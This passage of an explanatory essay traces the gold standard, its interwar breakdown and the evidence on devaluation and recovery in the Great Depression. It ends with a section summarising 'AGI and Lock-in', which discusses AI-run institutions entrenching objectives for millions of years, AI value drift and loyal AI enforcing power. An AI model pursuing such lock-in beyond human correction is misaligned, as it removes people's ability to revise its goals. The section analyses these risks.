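A government therefore has to choose how strongly to commit. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that a stronger commitment to an exchange rate increases the penalty for deviating from it, which is a key reason governments hold back from strong commitments.

### The gold standard before 1914

Under the gold standard, a government fixed the price of gold in its currency and promised to exchange notes for gold at that price. Britain kept the same price from 1717 to 1931, apart from two long suspensions. Because many countries fixed their currencies to gold, the exchange rates between those currencies were also nearly fixed.

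Bordo and Kydland argue that the main benefit of promising gold at a fixed price was to public finance. A government at war can avoid very high taxes by borrowing, but lenders may fear that it will create inflation and repay them in money that buys less. In one model they describe, a government that cannot commit itself always defaults, so nobody lends to it. The promise helped reassure lenders.

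Bordo and Kydland interpret the gold standard as a rule with an escape clause for major wars. A government could stop exchanging notes for gold during a war and for some time afterwards, as long as it then returned to the old price. Britain suspended payments in gold in February 1797, when people were rushing to withdraw money from the banks and the government feared a French invasion. The suspension was supposed to last for months but continued until 1821, six years after the wars ended, when Britain returned to the old price. Bordo and Kydland suggest that this return may have helped the government borrow so much in the First World War, after which it went back to the old price in 1925.

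Prices and wages had to fall before a country could return to the old gold price, so many people opposed returning. In the United States, which had issued paper money during the Civil War, Congress voted by a majority of one to resume gold payments. Estimates of investors' expectations suggest that they mostly trusted the government to return to gold, though the election of 1876 briefly put this in doubt.

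The existence of an escape clause is easier to see in hindsight. Nobody had written down how long a suspension could last, and the Bank of England repeatedly asked for more time after 1815. Bordo and Kydland count these postponements as discretion rather than part of the rule. They also accept that it is hard to distinguish a suspension under the rule from the end of the rule, the distinction that mattered to someone deciding whether to lend in 1816. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the gold standard had ill-defined rules that countries did not adhere to, but was still closer to a system of rules than what replaced it.

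Trust in the fixed price also made it cheaper to defend. When financial crises threatened in 1890 and 1907, private investors moved money into Britain. According to *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1991), the Bank of England was a profit-making institution and disliked holding gold that earned no interest. It therefore avoided hoarding gold that other countries needed, which helped the system run smoothly. The system worked for more than thirty years before the war without a major crisis over the exchange of notes for gold.

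### What changed after the First World War

In *Golden Fetters* (1992), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen attributes the gold standard's success before the First World War to credibility and to cooperation between central banks. Defending a currency often meant raising interest rates, which put people out of work. Before 1914, many of those people could not vote, so governments could put the currency first, and investors knew they would. After the war, more workers could vote, and unions and labour parties were stronger. Investors could no longer be sure that a government would accept high unemployment to protect its currency, so they were more likely to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

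The war had also left new borders, large debts between governments, and demands that Germany pay reparations. Britain was no longer strong enough to lead the system. Most of the world's monetary gold had gone to the United States and France, whose central banks had little reason not to accumulate more. The United States held more than 40% of the gold in the 24 countries that Bernanke and James studied. France's share rose from about 15% in 1928 to 32% in 1932, and French law largely prevented its central bank from putting the corresponding money into circulation.

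A country that lost gold had to reduce its money supply to protect what remained, but a country that gained gold didn't have to increase its money supply. Many central banks had to hold gold worth about 40% of the money they issued, so losing gold worth 1 million could force a central bank to withdraw 2.5 million from circulation. The system therefore pushed prices down. Falling prices made debts harder to repay, weakened banks, and made labour more expensive where wages fell more slowly than prices.

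Britain returned to the gold standard in 1925 at the pre-war price. The objective was the same, but voters had gained influence over governments, and the gold had moved to central banks that behaved differently. The gold standard's escape clause did not help because it covered wars and short banking panics but not a worldwide depression.

### Did leaving gold help countries recover?

Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1985, compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. For each, they plotted the change in industrial production against the change in the gold value of its currency. The line that best fits their data is

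production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 · (gold value of the currency in 1935)

Currency value and production are both percentages of their 1929 levels. The line gives production about 15% below its 1929 level for a country that kept its currency at full value, such as France, and about 13% above for one whose currency had lost 41% of its value, such as Britain. Countries whose currencies had fallen further also tended to have lower real wages and higher exports.

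Bernanke and James extended the comparison to 24 countries, including the United States, and followed them year by year. The table shows the approximate average growth of industrial production, in percent.

| Year | Countries on gold | Countries off gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | −18 | −6 |
| 1933 | 9 | 8 |
| 1934 | 3 | 12 |
| 1935 | 1 | 9 |

Over the four years, production grew about seven percentage points a year faster in countries off gold. The countries that left in 1931 had done slightly worse in 1930 and 1931 than the three that stayed on gold until 1936, so their faster growth was not simply an earlier advantage continuing.

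These comparisons do not prove that leaving gold caused the recovery. Governments chose when to leave, and those that left early may have differed in other ways that helped their economies. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that the faster-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth could hardly have forced them to devalue. They also argue that the choice depended largely on what had happened in the 1920s. France, which had been through a currency crisis, held to its new gold price, while Britain, which had successfully restored its old price, gave it up more readily. France's experience of broken promises about money seems to have made it less willing to revise one that had become harmful.

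Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2020), in *The Ends of 30 Big Depressions*, say that much of the earlier research did not identify cause and effect. They used countries' experiences in the 1920s to isolate the part of each devaluation that did not depend on conditions in the 1930s. They estimate that a 30% devaluation reduced the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) by about 4.8 percentage points, which made it cheaper to borrow and invest. Their method assumes that events in the 1920s affected later interest rates only through the decision about gold, an assumption that is hard to verify.

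As a check, Ellison and colleagues compared countries that left early with weighted averages of similar countries that stayed. They found good matches for only five, but in all five the real interest rate fell further than in the matching average. The published version, *The ends of 27 big depressions*, adds another method and also concludes that the effect was probably causal.

Lennard and Paker (2026), in *Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression*, compare industries within Britain rather than countries. They followed unemployment in 75 industries for five months on either side of September 1931, when Britain left the gold standard. All of them faced the same government and central bank, but a cheaper pound helped exporters most. Unemployment in export industries fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to non-exporting industries. Lennard and Paker estimate that the gain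 in exports put about 140,000 people back to work. This is good evidence for devaluation's effect through exports, but the comparison can't measure effects that reached all industries equally.

Britain's commitment to gold had seemed firm. In the weeks before Britain left gold, currency markets priced in a fall in the pound of at most 0.5%. By the end of September, the pound had fallen by more than 20% against four European currencies. In earlier work, Lennard found that leaving also had a drawback, because it increased uncertainty about economic policy.

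The strongest doubts concern the world as a whole. *The Gold Standard and the international dimension of the Great Depression* (Pensieroso and Restout, 2024) presents a model in which the Depression would have been milder if every country had returned to its 1929 gold price by 1932. But the model assumes that countries receiving gold would have let their money supply grow, which the United States and France had not done. The result is therefore weak evidence about what was best for a single country whose partners were hoarding gold.

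Eichengreen and Sachs also found that countries that devalued alone gained partly at others' expense, because gold flowed to them. They think a coordinated devaluation would have helped everyone. Staying on gold could hurt other countries too, because holding that objective fixed led governments to give up freer trade. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that countries that kept their gold price made more use of tariffs, import quotas and currency controls.

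Britain's experience supports both commitment and revision. Keeping the old gold price after 1815 probably made it easier to borrow a century later, so the benefits of a fixed objective can take a long time to appear. But by 1931 the commitment was putting people out of work, and the other countries whose cooperation had made it worthwhile were no longer cooperating.

### Objectives that could last for millions of years

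Britain ended its commitment to gold over a weekend, but *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that future AI could make commitments far more durable. The essay assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It claims that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen objective for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

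Institutions today lose track of what their founders wanted because the founders leave only written instructions. For instance, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, founders could preserve a mind that understood their purposes in detail and could judge new cases. Copies in many places would protect it from accidents, and digital error correction would keep it unchanged.

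The systems carrying out the objective would still have to learn, and learning might change their values. The essay suggests starting up an unchanged copy of the original mind for important decisions and telling it only what it needs to know. It also suggests letting several systems with different experiences vote. Voting gives little protection if the same experience changes them all, a weakness similar to that of the layers of airline security before 2001.

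Institutions also end because of invasion, rebellion, or the death of their leaders. AI systems would not age, and a government that relied on loyal AI systems would not need soldiers who might turn against it. If an institution already had unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them.

For any of this to happen, developers would first have to solve alignment, so that the systems had the intended objective. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would then have to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Even then, it might meet a more powerful alien civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* presents the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid, but expresses less certainty that AI systems would be aligned and stay that way. It expresses the most confidence about stability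 lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stopping all progress. The paper mainly discusses whether such an institution is feasible, and says much less about whether anyone would create one.

Such durable commitments could be very valuable. People could protect basic rights or permanently ban weapons that might destroy civilisation. Rival countries could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise that neither would trust the other to keep. This would solve the problem of Schelling's kidnapper and victim on a much larger scale. According to the essay, some stability may also be necessary to stop a future group from permanently imposing bad values.

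The danger is that the chosen values may be wrong or become wrong. In the fixed-rule example, doubling the range of shocks multiplied the loss by four, and an objective that lasts for millions of years will meet conditions far outside those its authors considered. An escape clause covers only the emergencies they thought of. An institution determined to avoid drift might even forbid the philosophical thinking that could reveal its mistakes.

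Lock-in might also happen without anyone choosing it. A government could begin by making itself stable for a few decades, then extend that to centuries as the technology improved. Each step might seem sensible, especially if AI were changing the world so fast that leaders feared for their own safety.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Sweden's rule on its gold currency was similar in that parliament could change it, but not quickly. The compromise would require some of the same technology as locking in particular values, and the institution would have to protect the voting from manipulation for as long as the institution lasted.
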